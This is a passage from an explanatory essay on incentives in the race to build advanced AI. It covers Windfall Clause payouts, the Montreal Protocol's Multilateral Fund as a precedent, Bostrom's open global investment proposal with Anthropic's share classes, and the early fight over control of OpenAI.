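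The model also assumes that the winner can divide its prize and give part of it away, whether the prize is profit, market share or economic power. That is reasonable for profits, but a state cannot easily give away half of a decisive strategic advantage. If profits are a small part of what the racers want, even pledging 100% of them leaves most of the enmity in place.

Bova and colleagues call the pledge credible because firms rarely want to abandon it once they learn who is ahead. Leaving would bring back the dangerous race, but this deterrent lasts only until someone wins. Once the AI works safely, the leader in the example could raise its payoff from 0.71 to 1 by keeping the money, which is the commitment problem again. They also note that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

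### Paying every loser, or only those that stop

A Windfall Clause pays out regardless of who raced. In the base example, the laggard still races when every loser receives 40, because racing yields 13 and stopping yields −10. The payout shrinks the gap between winning and losing from 150 to 110, which gives the laggard less reason to cut corners, but it only reduces the advantage of racing over stopping from 35 to 23.

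A mutual pledge would further narrow the laggard's gain from racing over stopping. If the laggard also had to pay 40 when it won, winning would be worth 60 to it, and racing would be worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × (−10) − 10 = 1, so it would still race. The pledge would have to exceed about 58 before the laggard stopped. The leader would object to paying that much, because it would have 32 left after winning unopposed, whereas it could expect 45 from a race without any pledge. A payout made only to those that stop would get the laggard to stop for just over 35.

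So a leader that wants its rival to stop should make the payout conditional, but someone must then check that the rival has stopped. An unconditional pledge needs no such check, and it can make a race safer even if nobody drops out. Developers can agree on such a pledge most easily before a leader emerges. If two developers with equal chances each pledged to pay the other 40 if it won, both would expect to receive as much as they paid. A leader with a 0.7 chance of winning would expect to lose 16.

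Developers could also reward rivals for racing safely. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled a race over many rounds in which a safe team can speed up another team that acted safely in the previous round, by slowing itself down. They focused on races where carelessness spreads although everyone would be better off with safe development. If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, this happens when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. In several scenarios the rewards led to safe choices and faster development. Punishing unsafe teams could also work, but it sometimes slowed innovation too much. Because the reward is help such as knowledge or staff, it can change who is ahead, unlike cash paid after the race. It also requires teams to see how safely their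 rivals are working.

### Adoption and newer proposals

No leading developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's cap on its first investors' returns as a precedent. OpenAI had this cap at the same time as a pledge to assist a rival close to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do).

Later work has focused on who should receive the money and why. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a body that would hold the donations for all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people and gradually raising the minimum. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents profit-sharing partly as compensation for the human work in AI training data, and raises the question of how that compensation should continue while the systems keep earning money.

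Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, and they accept that it loses its force once people's basic needs are met. They also think giving people technology can work better than giving them money, because foreign aid often comes with conditions and distortions. Mobile phones, for example, have helped people in poor countries earn a living and get information. They treat the claim to a say in how the technology is governed as a separate one that is probably valid for many advanced technologies, but they do not argue for it. The claim to benefit belongs to each person, whatever that person's government did in the race. A leader that honoured it would have to share with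 the citizens of a rival that kept racing, and could not withhold their share to make the rival stop.

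## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund: payments that brought in India and China

No developer has yet paid out under a Windfall Clause, but the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol has paid developing countries since 1991 to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A country gets money only if it has joined the treaty and accepted a deadline for stopping, a condition the Windfall Clause lacks.

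### The treaty before the fund

The ozone layer protects people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and aerosols, destroy it, as do the halons used in some fire extinguishers. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to return their CFC use to 1986 levels and then halve it by 1998–99. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year had ten more years to comply, but the treaty made no specific promise of money or technology to help them.

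China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the treaty's members already accounted for over 90% of production and consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. China and India therefore mattered mainly for how much they might use later. If each of their roughly two billion people had come to use 0.3 kilograms a year, the total would have been 600,000 tonnes, more than half of the 1.16 million tonnes that Down To Earth's *The road ahead* gives for 1986.

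Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* draws on interviews with officials to describe how Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the protocol. The chemical ministry feared that newly built CFC factories would close and that China would have to import the substitutes. The State Planning Commission thought the country lacked the money and technology to switch. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because members of the treaty would stop buying Chinese refrigerators that contained CFCs. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. In 1989 Chinese delegates proposed an international fund, and India also lobbied for one. Both countries argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should bear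 most of the cost.

### What the London meeting offered

The members met in London in June 1990 to tighten the treaty. The United States had resisted the plan for a fund but changed its position shortly before the meeting, after Margaret Thatcher and others pressed President Bush. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that, in the same week, China estimated that complying would cost it about $40 million over the first three years. That was close to the figure from Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP.

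The meeting created a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993. Under UNEP's *Annex IV*, it could grow by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". An earlier UNEP working paper had estimated the capital needs of existing members at about $120 million, with another $100–120 million if India, China, Brazil and others joined. Thatcher offered at least $9 million from Britain, and up to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

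At the end of the meeting, the Indian delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese counterpart promised to recommend it to their governments. China joined in June 1991. That month, the members raised the fund by $40 million to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. The increase equalled China's own estimate of its costs. India joined in June 1992.

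### How the fund prices a project

Industrialised countries pay into the fund in proportion to their contributions to the United Nations, and no country pays more than 25% of the total. In the first budget the United States owed $13.3 million a year, Japan $7.1 million and the Soviet Union $6.3 million. Developing countries qualify for money if they stay below the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person. Singapore was among the few that had to pay instead, and it owed $69,041 a year.

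The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning those extra costs of complying with the treaty that its members have agreed to count. The list in UNEP's *Annex IV* includes converting factories, retraining staff, buying patents and closing plants early. A project must use the most cost-effective option and deduct any savings. The fund pays higher running costs only for a limited transition period.

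A hypothetical factory makes 200,000 refrigerators a year and uses 150 tonnes of CFCs. Its transition period is two years.

| Item | Full cost | Fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment, including $300,000 for a machine already due for replacement | $1,200,000 | $900,000 |
| Patent licence | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Retraining and testing | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Dearer chemicals, at $1.50 per refrigerator for two years | $600,000 | $600,000 |
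| Savings on maintenance over two years | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Extra production line to raise output | $800,000 | $0 |
| Total | $2,750,000 | $1,650,000 |

The fund will not pay for the replacement machine or the extra line because the treaty did not cause those costs. The $1.65 million it does pay comes to $11 per kilogram of annual CFC use eliminated, a figure officials can use to compare the factory with other projects. After two years, the owner alone must pay for the more expensive chemicals, at a net cost of $250,000 a year.

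This method compensates a country for what it loses by stopping but gives it no share of what others gain. In the worked example of an AI race, any payout between 35 and 45 left both sides better off. This method would set the payout at about 35, so the leader would keep nearly all the benefit. India and China could accept such terms more easily because they would also benefit from protecting the ozone layer.

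Paying countries to close factories could also encourage them to build more. The 1990 list addresses this by allowing cut-off dates for claims about plants that must close early. A country with a large industry can still obtain a large payment. ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) reports that the fund agreed in 2013 to give China up to $385 million to end its production of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) by 2030. HCFCs are milder ozone-depleting chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. China also agreed to retire idle factory capacity.

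### Spending and results

The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total $6.2 billion, including a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Spending is lower because money left over from one period can count towards the next. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complained in December 2025 that the fund was spending too little of its current budget.

By 2005 the fund had approved about 5,000 projects in 139 countries. Projects completed by the end of 2004 had eliminated about 152,000 tonnes of consumption, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. Countries worldwide have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances under the treaty, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Much of that reduction took place in rich countries, which received nothing from the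 fund. But the 147 countries eligible for funding were also ahead of their required cuts in HCFCs, together using 12,857 weighted tonnes in the latest figures from EIA (2025), the campaign group's briefing.

Since the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the treaty has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated that recipients would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Specialists from India, China and Uganda, as well as from the United States and Britain, helped prepare the panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). In November 2026 governments approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).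 That is little more than half of the panel's lower estimate and 28% less than the previous budget.

### Who controls the money

Developing countries wanted a say over the fund as well as payments from it. In London, several of them asked for an executive committee under the direct authority of the treaty's members. One major potential contributor wanted no new bureaucracy and asked that the World Bank finance the investments.

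The fund's Executive Committee has seven members from paying countries and seven from receiving countries, and the chair alternates between the two groups. Under UNEP's *Annex V*, the committee tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of all the votes and a majority within each group. When all fourteen members vote, it needs at least ten votes, including at least four from each group, so any four members of the same group can block it. The United States paid a quarter of the first budget but had one of the fourteen votes, whereas in the satellite organisation Intelsat, a member's votes depended on its ownership share.

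The committee decides which projects are eligible and approves those above $500,000. The full membership sets the overall budget under a similar double-majority rule. The 1987 text published by EUR-Lex gave heavy users most of the influence over whether to cancel the later cuts in CFC production, because that vote needed support from members responsible for two-thirds of consumption. Under the London rule, by contrast, poor countries that used very little could together block a decision about the fund.

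As well as money, the offer gave recipients power over how the fund spent it, but no power over the companies developing substitutes. An equivalent AI fund would let laggards vote on which losses deserved compensation, but not veto the leader's next training run.

Recipients also could not use their vote to make donors pay. By December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts believe rich countries slowed their contributions once developing countries had joined. According to Sharma's *The phase continues* (1995), India had expected about $2 billion but had received just over $10 million by mid-1995. Recipients could likewise vote down the small budget of 2026, but they could not pass a larger one without a majority of the payers.

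The timing of their own obligations gave recipients better protection. China did not have to freeze its CFC use until 1999, eight years after the fund began. The protocol's members also acknowledged in the London text that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. A country that received too little could notify the other members, who then had to meet to consider its case before they could begin non-compliance proceedings against it. China used this link in 1996 by promising to meet its obligations if the funds and technology arrived.

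From the mid-1990s the fund also offered to finance whole industries in yearly instalments. China received the next payment only if the industry had met that year's target. This reduced the risk for both sides, since donors could stop paying if China missed a target, and China could stop phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals if the money did not come. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* finds this approach far more effective than financing individual projects, because it closed major loopholes. With project financing, one factory could convert while another expanded.

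### The dispute over technology

India wanted technology as well as money. A few Western chemical companies held much of the knowledge needed to make substitutes, and India asked for a treaty that would force them to share it. Richard Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, recalled in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that industrialised countries saw this as "environmental blackmail". According to The Hindu, the proposal failed after China softened its position, which left India looking like the holdout.

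Under the London text, members must instead take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions". Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, told Parliament that governments could not guarantee a transfer "because they do not own the technology" (Hansard, 1990).

Indian firms then had trouble buying the technology for HFC-134a, an important substitute in refrigeration and air conditioning. Down To Earth's *The gas game* reports that the patent holders asked for prohibitive prices and that the fund would not pay for patents or royalties. The fund's list of eligible costs had included both since 1990, so the refusal must have come from how it applied the list. Many developing countries moved instead to HCFCs, which were cheaper, but they later had to give those up too.

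Other evidence suggests that the patents were less of an obstacle. The Indian company SRF says it developed HFC-134a with Indian technology. IGSD's *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014) argues that patents have not historically prevented developing countries from expanding production, partly because many had expired by the time those countries had to switch. C2ES (2015) reports that China and India made half of the world's HFCs by 2015. India's experience suggests that a determined firm could work around the patents, but that it needed time and had to do its own research.

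### Why India and China joined

Chinese officials treated the fund as a condition of joining, and China joined within a year of getting it. That is good evidence that the money mattered, but China also faced trade pressure at the time. The treaty banned members from importing CFCs from non-members from 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them from 1993. China imported 40% of its CFCs in 1991. If it had stayed out, it would have lost much of that supply and export markets for its refrigerators.

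The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade restrictions were central to the treaty's success. But the original treaty already restricted trade with non-members, and that had not persuaded China or India to sign. The bans were only starting to take effect when the fund appeared, so the timing doesn't show whether the bans or the fund brought the two countries in. It seems most likely that the bans made staying out expensive and the fund made joining affordable. A penalty for refusing also reduces the payment needed. In the worked example, a sanction that added 10 to the laggard's cost of racing would cut the minimum payout from 35 to 25.

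However, the sanction must end when the laggard agrees. China could escape the CFC bans by joining the treaty, but American restrictions on advanced chips offer no similar exit. They slow China down without giving it a reason to sign an agreement.

Substitutes also made the deal cheaper than governments had feared. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that they cost far less than predicted. China's response to controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages ozone, suggests how much affordable substitutes mattered. A 1992 amendment brought methyl bromide under the treaty, but China had no commercially viable replacement and declined to ratify for about ten years. The fund did not change China's mind, although the comparison is imperfect because China could get little help with methyl bromide until it ratified.

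The deal also put little national power at stake. Even if India and China had received all of the extra $80 million, it would have come to about four cents per person over three years. Western chemical companies stood to profit from selling substitutes, but this did not threaten either country's security, so there was little reason to worry about relative gains. China also wanted to look like a responsible power and keep its leading voice among developing countries.

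These favourable conditions explain why some scholars are cautious about copying the fund. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, bases his warning on China's and India's reasons for joining. DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman had already called the fund a "partial success story" in the title of a 1996 chapter. The donors were also cautious, accepting a clause that said the fund would not prejudice arrangements for other environmental problems.

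### How far the comparison with AI holds

An engineer can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, and both sides can check the invoice. Some costs of stopping an AI programme can be estimated and checked in the same way, such as cancelled chip orders, idle data centres and redundant staff. But these costs don't include the value of the chance to win, which was the main reason the laggard in the worked example needed a payout. That value depends on probabilities the two sides will dispute. The laggard has reason to exaggerate its chances, and engineers cannot verify them.

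Factories that stopped using CFCs could still make refrigerators. The nearest equivalent for an AI laggard would be permission to use the leader's models, which might replace its own in hospitals or offices. But the leader could cut off access to models in its data centres, whereas a donor can't shut down a converted factory that belongs to someone else. The laggard would also lose the research staff and experience it would need to start again. For a government that wants AI to protect its nuclear deterrent, a rival's model may be no substitute.

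Verification was easier for CFCs than it would be for AI, though still imperfect. CFCs escape into the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them whatever governments report. In 2018, after measurements had shown unexpected emissions of CFC-11, Chinese companies openly told Environmental Investigation Agency investigators that they were still using it, eight years after the global ban should have ended its use. *The atmosphere is not following protocol*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the companies estimated it was used in up to 70% or more of insulating products in China. A similar gap has since appeared between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, another greenhouse gas. Training an AI model releases no distinctive gas, although large data centres use a lot of electricity. Delays in detecting cheating would also matter more for AI. The ozone layer takes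 decades to recover, so the treaty could survive a few years of cheating, but in an intelligence explosion a few months of secret training might decide the race.

China and India also gave up much less than an AI laggard would. They kept their chemical industries and could use more CFCs for years after joining. By 1997 China accounted for 30% of the world's remaining consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals and 34% of production, because rich countries had stopped first. In an AI deal, the laggard would instead stop while the leader continued. An offer closer to the Montreal Protocol would have the leader halt a dangerous kind of training first and pay the laggard to follow, while both kept the rest of their AI industries.

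## Open Global Investment: selling rivals shares in the leading developer

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people and governments worldwide, including rival governments, buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Unlike India and China, which the Multilateral Fund paid to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, the laggard in this model buys its stake. In return, it gets part of the leader's profits and, depending on the kind of share, some votes. Bostrom intends the model for the years before superintelligence and thinks the AI industry already roughly resembles it.

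### One company, many owners

In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", lists its shares on a stock exchange, and private investors, pension funds, charities and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) buy them. The company welcomes money from America's strategic rivals, perhaps with a limit of around 20% for any one country. The US government helps the company pull ahead by subsidising it, keeping advanced chips from its competitors and letting it buy those competitors. In another version, several companies compete, much as they do now, and a cautious investor can buy shares in each. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions.

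The host government keeps its ordinary powers in both versions. It can forbid an unsafe product or halt development until the company meets safety standards. Foreign governments can regulate what the company sells in their territory and vote as shareholders.

Bostrom hopes that rivals who own part of the leading developer will have less reason to race against or sabotage it. Politicians and investors in the host country who own shares would also have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. Because the model relies on company law and property rights that courts already enforce, it could start at once, whereas a treaty organisation might take years to set up.

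### Profits without votes

A share normally gives its owner both a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can separate them. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of share, all with a claim on profits. Class A carries one vote per share, Class B ten and Class C 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy Class A. Classes B and C could be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties could receive Class C. The United States might then use the right to buy Class C shares as a bargaining chip.

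He doesn't say how many shares each class would have, and the result depends heavily on the mix. Suppose the company has 1,000 shares with equal claims on its profits.

| Class | Shares | Share of profits | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 vote) | 900 | 90% | 900 | 7.6% |
| B (10 votes) | 90 | 9% | 900 | 7.6% |
| C (1,000 votes) | 10 | 1% | 10,000 | 84.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 11,800 | 100% |

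A state that buys 200 Class A shares reaches the 20% limit and gets 20% of the profits, but only 200 of the 11,800 votes, or 1.7%. The owners of the ten Class C shares can outvote everyone else while earning 1% of the profits.

If the state then signed the framework and swapped two of its Class A shares for Class C shares, it would still get 20% of the profits, but its votes would rise to 2,198, or 18.6%. It still could not block a decision that needed only a simple majority. It could veto the release of a new model, for example, only if the company's charter required more than 81.4% of the votes for that decision. A rival government should therefore care at least as much about the class of share and the voting rules as about the size of its stake.

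### What a shareholding does to the race

In the worked example, the laggard had a 0.3 chance of winning, and racing was worth −15 to it while stopping was worth −50. Suppose the leader's payoff of 100 from winning is all profit, and the laggard buys 20% of the leader's company. The shares pay 20 if the leader wins and nothing if the laggard does. Since the leader has a 0.7 chance of winning, a fair price is 14.

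If the laggard buys the shares and keeps racing, it gets back on average what it paid, so racing is still worth −15. If it buys them and stops, the leader is sure to win and the shares rise from 14 to 20. This gain of 6 raises the value of stopping from −50 to −44, so the laggard still races. Even if it bought the entire company at a fair price of 70, stopping would be worth only −20.

Shares sold at the market price are therefore weak compensation. The leader could instead give shares to a laggard that stops, but that is another form of conditional payout, and it would require just over 35% of the company, well above Bostrom's limit. Early investors do get better than a fair bet if the market undervalues a company. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) reports that GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, has invested more than $4.5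 billion in the AI developer Anthropic since 2025. By November 2026 the stake was worth about $15 billion. But a state that waits until a developer has clearly taken the lead will pay a price that reflects that lead.

Shares have one advantage over a promised payout, which is that the laggard owns them from the start and can sell them before the race ends if it begins to distrust the leader. Once it sells, though, it no longer profits from the leader's success, so it has one less reason to hold back.

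### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Chong's *'IPO and beyond'* reports that it was the largest stock-market debut on record, raising about $81.3 billion at $83 a share and valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion. Public investors can now own part of a frontier developer directly, as Bostrom wanted, but they have very little control over it. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists the five classes of share in the company's filing.

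| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on most matters |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees who have no financial stake | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mostly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires them |
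| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues |

The trust chooses most of the directors. The founders' 50.1% presumably lets them choose the rest, since they would win even if every Class A shareholder voted against them. The founders can lose this power. If fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the special share without paying for it.

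The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) describes the trust as part of a structure meant to protect Anthropic's public mission from financial pressure. It may well do that, but it protects the company just as effectively from the wishes of foreign governments.

GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, owns about 1% of the company, or roughly 181 million shares at the offer price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder's holding of around 240 million shares carries 1.6% of the votes, so GIC would have about 1.2% if all its shares are Class A. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, which bought into Anthropic in 2025, sees large language models, like cloud computing or mobile networks, as basic infrastructure for other applications, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). Forge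 Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, also lists Temasek of Singapore and MGX of Abu Dhabi among the investors. None of these funds appears to have a seat on Anthropic's board. Gulf funds have also bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

All of them belong to states on good terms with Washington. Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong* reports, citing people who spoke to Bloomberg, that institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong could not take part in the listing. Several banks refused their orders or thought the institutions were unlikely to receive shares, partly because of American rules on the arms trade. The family office of one Chinese technology founder tried to buy through a trust in the British Virgin Islands. SpaceX had excluded the same investors from its listing earlier in the year, but they could buy its shares once trading began. If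 the same happens with Anthropic, Chinese investors will be able to share in its profits, but no American official will have offered them anything in exchange for restraint.

### Whether the rich would own it all

Selling AGI to investors means people with more money can buy more of it, and Bostrom accepts that each person in a poor country would have very little influence. He replies that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives, such as a private American company or a government-run project like the Manhattan Project.

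To support this, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. It is about 0.89 for global wealth. Nobody has measured it precisely for share ownership, but he estimates 0.90 to 0.92, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but about 35% of all wealth.

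For the American project, he assumes that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. When a fraction *f* of the world owns everything in equal parts, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *f*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient is about 0.96. By this measure, the government project is more unequal than a company with worldwide shareholders, even on the generous assumption that Americans share it equally.

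The measure leaves out who the owners are. A project owned equally by a tenth of humanity would score 0.90, whether those people lived on every continent or in a single country. Where the owners live matters far more to a rival government than the difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.96.

Bostrom uses the same Gini coefficient for financial gains and influence, which works only if each share carries the same number of votes. If AGI Corp had Anthropic's voting rules instead, seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes, and shareholders as unequal as the world's present ones would hold the other 49.9%. The Gini coefficient for votes would then be 0.501 + 0.499 × 0.91, or about 0.955, practically the same as for the American project. This figure still doesn't include the trust's power over the board or the influence that Americans would have over the company through their own government.

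Bostrom adds that taxes on the company and its shareholders would spread the gains further, and that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. But he acknowledges that the company's own taxes would go mainly to the host country, which gives other countries a reason to prefer a jointly owned body like Intelsat. Buying a large stake is also expensive. A fifth of Anthropic would have cost about $300 billion at the offer price, more than most governments spend in a year.

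His comparison is most persuasive for a country with no AI programme of its own, since it would own nothing of an American government project. A country that is behind but still racing could instead try to win.

### The host government's power over shareholders

If AGI Corp became hugely profitable or central to national defence, the American government might be tempted to nationalise it, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom suggests several ways to make this harder:

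- American leaders could promise to respect the company's independence, ideally in laws and treaties.
- The company could hold some of its intellectual property through overseas companies, much as oil and mining firms protect themselves in unstable countries.
- It could keep data centres and model weights abroad, where Washington could not easily reach them and foreign governments could seize them if it broke its word.
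- Foreign governments could share control of remote kill switches in the data centres, which would add a control right to their shares.
- Influential shareholders at home and abroad could lobby against a seizure.

Some of these protections would work better for a mine than for an AI model. A government that seizes a mining company's headquarters doesn't get its mines in other countries, but it needs only one copy of a model's weights to have the whole model. Each extra copy abroad also gives thieves another target.

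American property law is a stronger protection than a treaty. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, including foreigners' property, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. But the president can freeze a hostile state's assets in an emergency. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Chinese shares in AGI Corp would face the same risk, especially in a military crisis.

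The government can also restrict foreign shareholders without taking anything from them. Bostrom notes that a federal committee already reviews foreign investments in sensitive companies, and can block a stake or limit the votes and information that come with it. Shares also don't guarantee access to the product. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Even a government that owned shares and relied on those models would have lost them until the department later lifted the restrictions.

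The company itself may do better in court. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a vendor's page and therefore weaker evidence than a court document, reports that in August a federal court ruled the designation unlawful retaliation. If so, the ruling came about six months after the designation, which could be too late in an intelligence explosion.

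Bostrom concedes much of this objection. He thinks the US government may restrict sales of the best systems, and that a state such as China may keep racing even if it owns a large stake and trusts the United States to respect it. But he argues that China would have even more reason to race against a US government project or a private company, because it would have no votes and no prospect of sharing the profits. If China wanted stronger assurances, the two governments could add an arms control agreement or a non-aggression pact.

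Companies already race against developers they partly own. Alphabet's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, yet Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic, counting shares Anthropic has yet to issue. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), the stake was worth around $149 billion at the offer price and consists of non-voting shares. Microsoft likewise develops its own models while owning a large part of OpenAI. Both companies have kept competing, but neither had to stop to keep its shares, so their behaviour doesn't show what an offer of shares conditional on stopping could achieve.

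Bostrom claims only that shares might make rivals race somewhat less urgently or on a smaller scale. He thinks they could be enough to dissuade rivals from racing if it became obviously and extremely dangerous. In the worked example, suppose that a race might cause a catastrophe in which the laggard would lose a further 1,000, and that the leader could avoid this danger by working alone. Without shares, the laggard would stop once it put the probability of catastrophe above 3.5%. With a 20% stake bought at the earlier price, it would stop at about 2.9%.

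## Musk, Microsoft and OpenAI: what partners and rivals bargained for

Anthropic's public shareholders accepted a share of the profits with few votes. OpenAI's founders and its largest partner, Microsoft, had to negotiate how much profit and voting power they would get. Lawsuits have since made many of the founders' emails public.

### The fight for control of OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk feared that Google's AI company DeepMind would win, and in a 2016 email he accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. By 2017 the founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing and would have to raise the money through a for-profit company. They then had to agree on who would own and run that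 company.

Emails that OpenAI (2024) published show that Musk asked for 50% to 60% of the shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. He would appoint four directors through his investment round, and the ordinary shareholders would appoint three. Once the board had grown to 16, he would have 25% of the votes, the least he would accept. But a new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, Musk's four appointees could outvote the other three and block any new director, so he could have kept his majority as long as he wanted.

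In an email to Musk on 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman objected that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They feared he would keep this control as AGI came closer, whatever his intentions when they wrote. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI.

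They had been willing to give up their own equity and make themselves easy to fire. They also admitted that they hadn't pressed Musk about control because they expected to make money within two or three years and "thought that our equity is good enough". Their financial stake had compensated them for the lack of control until they thought about what success would mean. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked why he wanted so much to be chief executive and how AGI related to his political goals.

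Musk answered within minutes that the discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, since otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". In January 2018 he proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI says this would have given it a billion-dollar budget immediately, but its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left in February, and that December he estimated OpenAI's chance of staying relevant against Google at 0%.

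OpenAI was the laggard at that point, and its founders clearly rated its chances higher than Musk did. What a laggard would accept to stop depends on its own estimate of its chances, so a leader as pessimistic about its rival as Musk was about OpenAI would offer far too little.

### What each side says happened

Musk says he paid for a charity and the others turned it into a business. In court he relied on Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces at greater length. Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him. In his 2024 complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk called OpenAI a "de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

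OpenAI replies that Musk himself registered a for-profit company in September 2017, and that talks failed because he insisted on full control. It says Brockman's notes show that he and Sutskever considered, but never accepted, Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit. OpenAI also says that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, had been hurt before by not having control, and talked about his children controlling AGI. These last claims come from his opponents. Both sides chose passages that helped their case, but Musk did demand initial control in his own email.

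A jury in Oakland rejected Musk's lawsuit on 18 May 2026. He had sought up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The jury found only that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding, so neither decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that xAI, the rival developer he founded in 2023, has taken a separate case to the same court, accusing OpenAI of stealing data-centre trade secrets.

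Each side has also turned down a financial offer from the other. OpenAI says it offered Musk equity in its for-profit arm several times and that he declined. Musk was already so rich that shares without control could hardly compensate him. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, and Altman answered that OpenAI was not for sale, as Fortune (2025) reports. Price may have played some part in that refusal, since less than a year later OpenAI valued the nonprofit's equity at about $130 billion.

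### Microsoft's price for its partnership

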